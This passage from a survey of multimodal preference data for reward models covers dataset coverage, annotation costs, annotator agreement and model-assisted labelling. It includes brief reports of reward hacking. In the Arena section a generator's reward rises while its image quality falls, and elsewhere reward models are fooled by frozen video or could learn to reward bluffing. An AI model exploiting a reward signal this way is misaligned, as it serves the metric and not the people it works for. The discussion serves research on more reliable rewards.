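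| TA2A | Answering a spoken question aloud | 965 speech pairs; about 1,400 music pairs | 165,700 and 13,356 speech pairs |

Image editing is the best supplied of the nine combinations. *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) took 9,557 images with editing instructions, mostly from existing benchmarks, and used six models to generate 12 edits of each. Trained annotators scored seven of the 12 edits from 1 to 4, once for following the instruction and once for visual quality. Seven edits form 21 pairs, and 9,557 × 21 is 200,697, so the dataset's 200,000 preference pairs apparently come from about 67,000 scored edits. That is still a lot of human work, but much less than making 200,000 separate choices.

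Video editing has far less preference data. *VEFX-Bench* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,049 edited videos that annotators scored on a four-point scale, and a builder can pair edits that share a source clip and an instruction. *Timeline-Bench* (2026) contains 863 direct comparisons, each judged by three professional video editors. But every pair compares an AI agent's edit with the task's reference edit, so a reward model trained on these pairs might learn only to recognise the reference.

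*Reg-DPO* (2025) provides 4,932 manually annotated image-to-video pairs, all showing human activities. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) has people compare the outputs of nine generators given the same text and image, which makes 36 pairs possible per prompt, but it uses the comparisons to evaluate the generators rather than train them. For video-to-audio, Chan and colleagues used a small scoring network to choose the preferred soundtrack in most of the V2A-DPO pairs.

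Preference pairs for spoken replies are plentiful, but few record human choices. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has 165,700 pairs built from recorded telephone conversations, all labelled automatically. *SDiaReward* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 13,356 pairs in which the winner is known in advance. In 10,856 of them, a recording of real people talking is preferred to a synthetic version of the same dialogue. In the other 2,500, a script rewritten to sound like natural conversation is preferred to the original written-style script, with both read by the same synthetic voices. *Hearing Between the Lines* (2026) uses two collections of human choices between spoken replies, SpeakBench with 508 examples and S2S-Arena with 457.

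Some music generators also take a recording as part of the prompt, for example to continue a melody. In *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) collected 4,027 human-judged pairs of musical clips. They report that 35.6% of their samples have an audio prompt, which would put about 1,400 pairs in the TA2A cell and the rest under T2A.

Audio-to-video has by far the most preference pairs, but nearly all of them concern faces. *FantasyTalking2* (2025) takes a voice recording and a portrait as input. A model trained on about 10,000 human-labelled samples produced its 410,000 pairs. *FMReward* (2026) has 65,574 annotated pairs of 3D facial movements rather than ordinary videos. Neither dataset is useful for training a model to generate video from other sounds, such as a thunderstorm.

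The thumbnail rankings barely fit the input-output combination they are listed under. In *What Would You Click?* (2026), participants choose their three favourite thumbnails before they watch the video, and judge them only on appeal, design and layout. The rankings therefore show which picture people like, regardless of what the video contains. After watching, participants say how well the video matched their expectations, but only for the thumbnail they had already chosen.

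### Thin cells and outdated cells

Without preference data for a combination of input and output, a builder cannot even test a reward model on it. A few hundred careful comparisons are often enough for testing, since they can reveal a large weakness, but training needs more. The amount of data can differ greatly between combinations. Wu and colleagues list HPSv3, a dataset of human preferences for generated images, at about 1.17 million examples, more than 200 times as many as the manually annotated image-to-video set.

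A cell with many preference pairs can still cover a narrow range of content. In T2A, most of the newer human judgements are about music. *TuneJury* (2026) alone trains on about 17,500 human-rated pairs of musical clips, and Ma and colleagues list several smaller collections. These would help little with non-musical sounds such as rain on a tin roof, for which Align-Anything's roughly 5,000 pairs remain one of the few sources.

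*SAFESORA* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 51,691 human comparisons of generated videos, more than three times the T2V pairs of Align-Anything and Omni-RewardData combined. However, it is dated, because its videos come from early generators such as Pika, VideoCrafter2 and Hotshot-XL. Annotators marked each video for 12 kinds of harm, then chose the more helpful video and, separately, the less harmful one. This fills a gap, since Align-Anything's rubric does not score harm. SAFESORA's guidelines also favor videos in which things happen over those that only pan across a still scene.

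Like judgements of quality, judgements of harm can become less useful as video generators improve, even though a violent scene is violent at any resolution. About 49% of the SafeSora prompts could lead to harmful videos, but annotators marked only 24% of the videos as harmful. Dai and colleagues suggest that the generators were too weak at following instructions to depict everything the prompts asked for. A current generator would depict much more of what was asked, so the old videos give a safety model few examples of the harms that now matter most.

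*GenRM-Flow* (2026) has since added newer data to the T2V cell. It generated 48,757 videos from 7,170 prompts with ten models, including the recent Kling 3.0 and older ones such as Wan 2.1 and Sora. After removing annotations with low agreement and rebalancing the categories and model pairs, it kept 84,597 preference pairs. A builder with an outdated dataset can do something similar on a smaller scale by reusing its prompts, which become outdated more slowly than responses. SafeSora's 14,711 prompts, for example, are still usable with new generators, but the comparisons would have to be redone.

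### Why the gaps are where they are

Some combinations were not covered mainly because no model could produce good responses for them, and preferences between poor responses are not useful. To get answers that combined several media, Ji and colleagues had a language model operate separate image, audio and video tools because they considered end-to-end generators immature. *WavChat* (2024), a survey of spoken dialogue models, described preference work on them as "virtually absent".

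A lack of models that can generate the responses is largely no longer an obstacle. In the table of models by An and colleagues, LTX-2.3 accepts all four modalities and generates video with sound, and Qwen3-Omni accepts all four and produces text and speech. LongCat-Next accepts and produces text, images and audio, so it could supply responses for TI2A and TA2I, the two combinations for which no data was found. But AnyGPT could already do the same in February 2024, which suggests that a lack of generators does not fully explain those two gaps. Probably few people have yet wanted to generate images from sounds or music from images enough to build a dataset.

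Annotation speed has improved much less. Timeline-Bench requires both videos to play to the end at normal speed with sound before its editors can answer, and better generators will not shorten that. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) attributes the scarcity of good video preference data to costly annotation and complex construction. It avoids the problem by having models answer questions whose correct answers are already known, which produced 35,000 TV2T pairs without human annotation. This works well for questions such as how many people enter a room, but it cannot settle which of two soundtracks better suits the scene.

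Public prompts are also scarce outside text and images. Dai and colleagues found 6,552 real requests for videos, most of them from channels on the chat service Discord, and wrote or adapted the other 8,159. The problem is worse in the nine cells where the prompt includes a file, because people publish their requests far more readily than their family videos or voice messages. Gao and colleagues therefore used Gemini 3 Flash to generate suitable edits for stock footage. Companies with products have an advantage because they can collect prompts from their users. *Step-Audio-EditX Technical Report* (2025) describes collecting real recordings and text prompts this way, then having people rate 20 responses to each.

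Researchers have paid more attention to pictures than to sound. An and colleagues list 13 datasets, benchmarks and methods in the preference section of their training data table, and none is for audio. For *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2025), Broukhim, Shen and colleagues screened about 500 papers, most of which they found in March 2025 by searching for terms related to both audio and preference learning. Only 30 applied preference learning to audio. They left the word "speech" out of their search because it returned too many irrelevant papers, so they may have missed some work on spoken replies. Most of the audio datasets in this section are newer than the search.

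### Does every cell need its own data?

The four cells in the text column, where the answers are written, can probably share much of their preference data. In experiments on both Omni-RewardData and Omni-Preference, training a judge on answers about one medium also made it better at judging answers about another.

There is also some evidence that automatic pairs can replace human ones for generated media. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) trained one music generator on 32,000 human-annotated pairs and another on 32,000 pairs that several reward models had chosen from the same clips. The two performed similarly, but on automatic metrics, which could easily favour the generator trained on pairs that other automatic measures had picked.

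*IsoVRBench* builds preference pairs without a judge by damaging one property of a generated video, leaving the rest alone, and labeling the original as better. A reward model trained on these pairs scored 3.8 points higher on the benchmark VBench-2.0 than its counterpart trained on a larger set of human preferences. People also preferred videos from a generator tuned with this reward model to videos from one tuned on the human data, and combining the two kinds of data helped further. In pairs where the only damage was that the frames were in the wrong order, people always picked the original, but the best existing reward model did so only 60.8% of the time. A combination of input and output with plenty of preference data can therefore still lack the comparisons that teach a reward model to recognize an obvious fault.

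The case against relying on transfer is strongest in editing. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models made for generated video could also judge edited video in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*. They made three worse copies of each real edit. Two held frames for longer, which made the movement jerky, and one was completely frozen. They checked how often a reward model gave its top score to one of the copies.

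| Judge | A worse copy scored highest |
|---|---|
| Random choice among the four | 75% |
| VideoReward, overall score | 76% |
| VideoReward, motion-quality score | 98% |
| VideoScore | 80% |
| Composite of standard editing metrics | 97% |
| Li and colleagues' own model | 0% |

The first row is a calculation added here for comparison. Three of the four candidates are bad, so a judge picking at random would be wrong 75% of the time. By that standard, the overall scores of VideoReward and VideoScore are almost insensitive to the lost movement, rather than strongly biased towards it. The motion-quality score does worse than random picking because it consistently rates still clips as smooth. In a separate test, 25 people preferred the original to the mildly jerky copy in 96% of votes. Claude Opus 4.8, a recent general-purpose model, penalised frozen clips but gave the originals and the mildly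 jerky copies similar scores.

The fault also gets worse during training. When Li and colleagues tuned a video editor to score higher on the composite, movement fell by 61%. It fell by 21% when they tuned for VideoScore instead, and stayed about the same when they tuned for their own model.

That model was trained mostly on automatically constructed pairs. Some compared real edits with slowed copies, and others compared real edits with copies that had random fake movement, so that the model would not simply reward more motion. This training alone produced a narrow motion detector, and its scores correlated with human quality ratings at only 0.40. Tying its scores to those of an earlier model of general preferences raised the correlation to 0.57. Constructed pairs can thus teach a model to detect a known fault very well, but it still needs broader preference data to judge everything else.

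Editing models can also change things the user wanted left alone, a fault with no equivalent in plain generation. Gao and colleagues score this separately. If the instruction is to turn an apple into a banana and the model returns the video untouched, the edit gets the lowest mark for following the instruction and the highest for both visual quality and leaving the rest alone. Edits that look good but don't follow the instruction are common in their data, where 79% of edits scored 3 or 4 for visual quality and 41% got the lowest mark for following the instruction. A judge that had learnt from text-to-video pairs to reward good-looking video would often choose the wrong edit.

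Speech shows a similar split between words and sound. On a test by Lu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always chose the more conversational script (98.8%), but it chose the real recording over the synthetic copy only 72.6% of the time. Their own trained model chose the real recording 96.6% of the time, but one speech system made all the synthetic copies, so the model may partly have learnt to recognise that system's output. Every reply from a spoken assistant is also synthetic, so detecting a real human voice may not help much in choosing between two replies.

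*SageLM* (2025) first trains a speech judge on plentiful preferences about what a reply says, then on a small number about how it sounds. This compromise should suit most combinations of input and output. A builder can reuse judgements about meaning from combinations that already have plenty of data, and collect new ones only for faults specific to the combination being built. The new pairs should include some that are hard to judge. Step-Audio-EditX leaves these out of its human-rated data by keeping only pairs whose scores differ by more than 3 on a five-point scale. If the ratings are whole numbers, every pair it keeps has one response rated 5 and the other rated 1.

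### Choosing and combining outputs

Every cell in the grid represents a request in which the user has already chosen the type of response, but real requests often leave this open. Someone who asks how to fold a paper crane might want text, pictures, a video or some mixture, and an any-to-any model has to choose. Ji and colleagues ran two small studies on this problem.

In one evaluation, 25 annotators voted on which modalities a reply should use for each of 100 prompts. They were told to add a modality only if it contributed something. A model's score on a prompt is the share of votes for the combination it produced, so a model that replies with text and an image scores 0.6 if 60% of annotators chose that combination. A reply that uses three modalities gets a third of its share, to discourage models from always using every modality.

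The models of 2024 did poorly. GPT-4o had the highest average score, 0.266, when the visual tool made still images, but its score fell to 0.163 when the tool made videos. Even a perfect chooser would score below 1 whenever the votes are split, so a score of 0.266 doesn't mean that GPT-4o chose badly three times out of four. The models tended to err by replying with text alone or using every available modality, whereas people varied their choice with the request. One hundred prompts are enough for a reasonable test but too few to train a model to choose better.

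In the other study, Ji and colleagues collected 5,000 preference pairs on replies that combined two modalities. Annotators judged whether the two parts concerned the same thing and agreed with each other. Under the guidelines, they were to ignore small flaws and not let the prompt influence the verdict. A reply with a picture and song of the same bird could therefore win even if the prompt asked for a different bird.

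The numbers on the rating scale in the guidelines' appendix were probably reversed by mistake. As published, 5 means that the parts contradict each other and 1 means that they fit exceptionally well. Yet a reply with factual errors can get "4 points" at most, which makes sense only if 5 is the best score, and the description of a 2 also refers to 5 as the better result. Anyone who copies the scale unchanged could end up with reversed labels.

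A judge model trained on the 5,000 pairs agreed with people 66.4% of the time, which Ji and colleagues consider similar to the agreement in other work on multimodal preferences. Its scores suggest that it was much better at judging text than audio. Across seven models and three sets of tools, its average score for the fit between text and visuals ranged from 0.29 to 0.76, while its average for the fit between visuals and audio stayed between 0.65 and 0.70. The models may have been that similar, since they all used the same few generators, but the judge may also have been barely able to distinguish a matching soundtrack from a wrong one.

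## What annotation costs and where human judgement is still needed

A builder who wants to fill one of the empty cells needs a budget. The cost of N usable pairs is roughly

N(kg + mtw) / q

Here k is the number of responses generated for each pair, and g is the cost of generating one. Each pair goes to m annotators, who each spend time t on it at wage w, and q is the share of pairs that pass the checks. The formula leaves out the costs of software, management and finding prompts.

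### From text to video with sound

Written answers cost almost nothing to generate. *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026) gives prices of about $0.10 for an image from Nano Banana Pro and $0.15 per second of video from Seedance 2.0, so a five-second clip costs $0.75. Developers who run open models on their own hardware may pay much less.

Annotation time depends on how fast a person can take in the responses. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, text pairs took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70 each. Comparing two pictures usually takes less time than comparing two long answers. *VQ-Jarvis* (2026), which concerns video restoration, saves time by playing both videos side by side, but soundtracks have to be judged one after the other. Very long videos take the most time. For *PlaylistEval* (2026), three people judged each of 152 pairs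 of written answers about such videos. This took 87 hours in all, or about 11 minutes per judgement, even though a model had already picked out the relevant moments.

Published wages are fairly similar. The *PlaylistEval* annotators earned $8.23 an hour on average, and those who worked on InterMT earned an estimated $8.56 to $10.23. Chen and colleagues hired the InterMT annotators through a company, so the project presumably paid more than these wages. Professional video editors or sound engineers would probably cost more.

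Builders also have more reasons to discard a pair when it contains video. *Reward Lightning* (2026) excludes pairs with black screens, subtitles, borders, severe distortion or clips that are too short. It also requires at least one video in each pair to be acceptable in motion, visual quality and match with the prompt. For comparison, about 62% of the items in Jin and colleagues' test set passed their checks.

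The table shows the formula applied to four kinds of pair, assuming a wage of $9 an hour, three annotators per pair and a survival rate of 80%. Figures marked with an asterisk are also assumptions.

| Pair | Two responses | Minutes per judgement | Three judgements | Cost per usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | $0.01* | 1.5* | $0.68 | $0.86 |
| Images | $0.20 | 0.5* | $0.23 | $0.53 |
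| Five-second videos with sound | $1.50 | 1* | $0.45 | $2.44 |
| Written answers about a very long video | $0.50* | 11.4 | $5.13 | $7.04 |

Human labour accounts for nearly all the cost of text pairs, and for most of the cost of pairs whose prompt contains a very long video. For short generated videos, the clips cost more than three times as much as the judgements, so a builder who pays commercial prices for clips saves little by spending less on annotators.

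### What low agreement costs

The value of m should depend on how reliable each annotator is. The formula used earlier for Align-Anything's annotators, A = a² + (1 − a)², links their agreement rate A to each person's accuracy a. It assumes that every pair has one right answer and that annotators make mistakes independently. Solving it for a gives

a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

Ji and colleagues measured agreement rates of 73.2% on T2T and 58.7% on T2A, which imply an accuracy of about 0.84 for text and 0.71 for audio. The table shows how often a majority vote would be right.

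| Task | One annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2T | 84% | 93% | 97% |
| T2I | 76% | 85% | 90% |
| T2V | 73% | 82% | 88% |
| T2A | 71% | 79% | 85% |

On these assumptions, a builder has to pay five people to judge a pair of audio clips as reliably as one person judges a pair of written answers. Stopping once three agree reduces the average to 3.9 judgements per pair without changing any result.

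Another option is to ask two people about each pair and discard the pairs they disagree on. The surviving T2A labels would be right 86% of the time, and each usable pair would take 3.4 judgements. But this wastes 41% of the clips and removes many of the hard pairs. It is cheaper than always asking five people only if a clip costs less than about 1.1 times as much as one judgement, so it suits sounds from a free generator better than videos at $0.75 each.

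These calculations are sensitive to small changes in agreement. If the ±5.8 points that Ji and colleagues report for T2A is a margin of error, the number of audio annotators needed to match one text annotator could be from 3 to about 17.

The assumptions can also be wrong. Annotators who all listen on laptop speakers will miss the same faint hiss, and adding more of them will not help. Pairs also differ in difficulty. If 17% of the audio pairs have an obvious winner and everyone guesses on the rest, agreement is still 58.7%. But each annotator is right only 59% of the time, and a majority vote is no more accurate, whether it has five annotators or five hundred. A builder can check for this by having ten people judge a small sample. If they split evenly on most pairs and agree completely on a few, extra votes will waste money.

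Differences in taste are a more basic problem. Suppose 70% of listeners prefer a piano soundtrack to a string quartet and 30% prefer the quartet. Two listeners chosen at random will agree 58% of the time, almost the same rate as for T2A, even though nobody has made a mistake. A large enough panel will almost always choose the piano, and a reward model trained on the majority label will learn nothing about the listeners who prefer the quartet.

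*TasteRoute* (2026) separates acceptability from personal preference. Nine annotators, five of them professional video creators, first use a shared rubric to decide whether each video is acceptable, then rank the videos by preference, with ties allowed. Each annotator's acceptability verdicts are kept separate, so one can rank a video that another has rejected. *Reward Lightning* instead aims for agreement. Its five professional annotators rated 200 pairs independently, discussed their conflicts and agreed on common standards before the main work began. They later reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68, which is high for video. Such training is useful for judging faults such as unnatural movement, but on matters of taste it may only teach annotators to apply the same taste.

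How many people should judge each pair also depends on whether the labels are for training or testing. In training, random mistakes partly cancel out across many pairs, so when responses cost little to generate, it can be better to label more pairs once each. A test set needs several judges per pair, because a reward model's correct choice is counted as an error if the label is wrong.

### MM-RLHF: people throughout

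Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, chose to have people make all the judgements. Their dataset has more than 120,000 comparison pairs of written answers about images and videos, including a set of safety questions. More than 50 annotators worked on it for two months, supported by eight researchers who checked samples and sent poor work back. (The conference summary of *MM-RLHF* calls all of the annotators experts.)

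The team selected about 30,000 questions from a pool of 10 million. Four models answered each image or safety question, and three answered each video question. Annotators scored every answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image or video, and ethics, and gave a short reason for each score. They then ranked the answers and explained the ranking.

Ranking produces pairs efficiently because putting four answers in order gives six comparisons. A question with a long answer took more than eight minutes on average according to the main text, or six according to the appendix. At eight minutes, that is 80 seconds per pair. But an annotator who misreads the picture can spoil all six pairs.

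Annotators could also turn ties into usable preference pairs. If all the answers were equally bad, they wrote a correct one to serve as the winner, and if all were equally good, they added errors to one to make a loser. This keeps q high, but errors added by a person may be easier to spot than those a model makes.

Zhang and colleagues do not publish wages or a total budget. If every question took eight minutes, the annotation would take 4,000 hours and cost about $36,000 at $9 an hour. Fifty people working full time for two months would work about 17,000 hours and cost $156,000. The cost per pair is therefore probably between $0.30 and $1.30, excluding researchers' pay. Checking and repeated work may explain part of the gap between the two estimates, or many annotators may have worked part time.

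The written reasons were accurate but too short to be good training material, so GPT-4o expanded them, with instructions to keep the annotator's points and add no speculation. Zhang and colleagues then trained a reward model to write a critique before giving a score. On their test of 170 pairs, its accuracy was 75% without critiques, 79% with the original short reasons and 85% with the expanded ones. The gap between 75% and 79% is only about seven pairs, so it could be noise. Accuracy rose to 93% when the model could read the human critiques during the test, partly because the same annotation process produced both the critiques and the correct rankings.

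Zhang and colleagues argue that human annotators were necessary because models miss small differences and fail to detect faulty questions. In one example, a geometry problem did not include enough information to calculate the line length it required. GPT-4o ranked an incorrect attempt first, but the human annotators recognised that the problem had no solution.

Their results support only part of this argument. They describe long answers as especially hard for models to judge, but GPT-4o agreed with the human ranking on 95% of those test pairs and on only 56% of the pairs for questions with short answers. Both figures are rough because there were only about ten questions of each type, and they come from a model more than two years old. Still, a builder should not assume that the pairs that take people longest are also the hardest for a model.

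Zhang and colleagues also found that training on the human-ranked pairs worked much better than training on pairs ranked by reward models. However, the human-ranked answers came from large models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the others came from the 7-billion-parameter model being trained. Better answers, rather than human ranking, could explain much of the difference.

### Votes from the public and a hired crowd

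Public voting avoids the cost of annotators' wages. On Arena, people compare images from two models without knowing which model made which. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used about 5 million of these votes, collected between April 2025 and June 2026 and covering more than 100 text-to-image models. That is about 80,000 votes a week, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week from the paid team behind *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

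The images still cost money, about $1 million if every vote needed two new ones at $0.10 each, although many of the models may have been cheaper. Only a service that people already want to use can collect votes this way. Ban and colleagues plan to release just 1,000 training examples, so other builders cannot reuse the full set.

The builder also gives up control over what people judge. Ban and colleagues removed careless voters and poor prompts, but could not make the remaining voters check every detail. The votes captured general appeal well but contained little information about whether an image included everything in the prompt. When the researchers trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev on a reward model built from the votes, its reward kept rising while the actual quality of its images levelled off and then fell. They also saw reward models encourage unrequested, garbled text, and realistic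 images where the prompt asked for a cartoon.

To correct this, Gemini wrote about 182,000 yes-or-no questions for 10,000 prompts, such as whether a requested object is present. Another model answered them for each generated image. Further checks cancelled the reward for known tricks. With these additions, FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points on Arena's leaderboard, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with the original version. Ideogram-4, a stronger generator, gained only about 20 points, and the margins of error are large enough that the true gain could be much smaller. Both results come from the same site as the training votes, so they do not show whether other audiences would agree.

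A hired crowd gives the builder more control over the questions. *Beyond Image Preferences* (Kuhlmann-Joergensen, 2025) describes 1.5 million annotations of 13,000 generated images, which the company Rapidata collected from 152,684 people, about ten per person. At least 20 people rated each image from 1 to 5 on style, coherence and match with the prompt. Others marked the words in the prompt that the image got wrong or tapped up to three problem areas in the image. Rapidata gave more weight to answers from people who had been reliable in the past.

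These marks are quick to make, and combining many of them shows how obvious a fault is. If three people in 20 select the word "bicycle", the problem is probably minor. But a tap doesn't show what is wrong. In one image with a missing cat and an extra dog, most people tapped the dog in the foreground, because there was no obvious place to mark the missing cat. In a written critique, an annotator could mention both problems in one sentence.

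The dataset also consists of ratings of single images, so a builder has to make the preference pairs afterwards from images that share a prompt. Rating items one at a time is often much cheaper than collecting direct comparisons. In *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite*, five ratings for each of 4,500 videos require 22,500 viewings, while five judgements on each of the 18,000 possible pairs would require 180,000. But good videos often get the same rating, a problem that Align-Anything's scores share.

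| Method | What the builder gets | What the builder gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Trained team (MM-RLHF) | Rankings, scores and written reasons | Low cost and a wide range of annotators |
| Public votes (Arena) | Millions of choices on real requests | Control over prompts, and reasons for each choice |
| Hired crowd (Rapidata) | Many ratings and marks per image | Written explanations, and long attention from any one person |

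### What to give to models and what to give to people

Most large projects now use both people and models. Models usually label easy pairs and draft explanations, while people label hard pairs and check the models' work. Huang and colleagues divided the work this way for video with sound because Gemini's labels matched people's on 80% of easy pairs but only 60% of hard ones. For *VQ-Jarvis*, people checked 1,000 comparisons made by a model, and experts labelled another 2,000 pairs.

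The savings from model labelling depend on the size of the dataset. Huang and colleagues had Gemini label 4,390 easy pairs. One human judgement per pair, at one minute each and $9 an hour, would have cost about $660, while generating the clips at $0.75 each would have cost nearly ten times as much. Model labels save much more in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, where people verified fewer than 500,000 text pairs and an automatic process selected tens of millions more. At that paper's prices, human labels for another 20 million pairs would cost between $2 million and $14 million.

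Dataset builders also need to know which pairs are easy before anyone labels them. One way is to set the difficulty when pairing the responses, as Huang and colleagues did. Another is to have two models judge each pair, or one model judge it twice with the responses in reverse order, and send pairs with conflicting verdicts to human annotators. This second method catches uncertain verdicts but misses confident mistakes.

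Explanations drafted by a model need more care than the usual arrangement provides. In MM-RLHF, a person identified the fault and GPT-4o improved the wording. For VAPref-10K, Gemini had to supply the specific reasons itself, and false ones could pass the filter. Having a person identify the fault first is safer and adds only a little work for the annotator, who has to write a phrase such as "whistle starts too early".

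Models can also save annotators time without judging the answers. In *PlaylistEval*, a model found the relevant moments in the videos, and the interface underlined the differences between the two answers. This probably helps most where watching takes up most of the budget. But the model may overlook the decisive moment, and the annotator would then never see it, so some annotators should search the full video for a sample of pairs.

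### Whether model labels pass on the model's mistakes

The main objection to model labels is that the new reward model will learn the labelling model's mistakes. On the faulty geometry problem, for example, a labelling model might prefer a confident wrong answer to an admission that the question cannot be answered. If it does this regularly, a reward model trained on its labels will reward bluffing, and adding more labels from the same model would reinforce the error.

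The results for VA-Judger, the reward model trained on VAPref-10K, are consistent with this concern. On easy pairs, where it learned mainly from Gemini's choices, its accuracy was 76%, compared with Gemini's 80%. On hard pairs from the same generators as its training data, where people had chosen the winners, its accuracy was 66%, compared with Gemini's 60%. The Gemini figures come from separate samples of 200 pairs, so neither difference is firm evidence. But the results suggest that a reward model can do better than the model that drafted its explanations if people make the final choices.

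Human labels also have this weakness. The Arena votes came entirely from people, yet an image generator could still exploit the reward model trained on them. The voters tended to overlook missing details, and a model with a checklist helped correct this. It therefore makes sense to divide the work by the kind of judgement required, as well as by difficulty. Models are well suited to checking a long list of specific requirements, even on a hard pair. People are needed to decide which requirements matter and to judge whether a voice sounds warm or a joke works, even when the difference is large.

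Human checks also have to look for patterns in the labelling model's errors. A random sample of 400 pairs can measure an overall error rate of 20% to within about four points. But if the model goes wrong mainly on clips with singing, and these are 5% of the dataset, the sample will contain only about 20 of them. Checking 100 pairs with singing, 100 with speech and 100 with background noise would be more likely to reveal the problem. Checkers should choose a winner before they see the model's answer.
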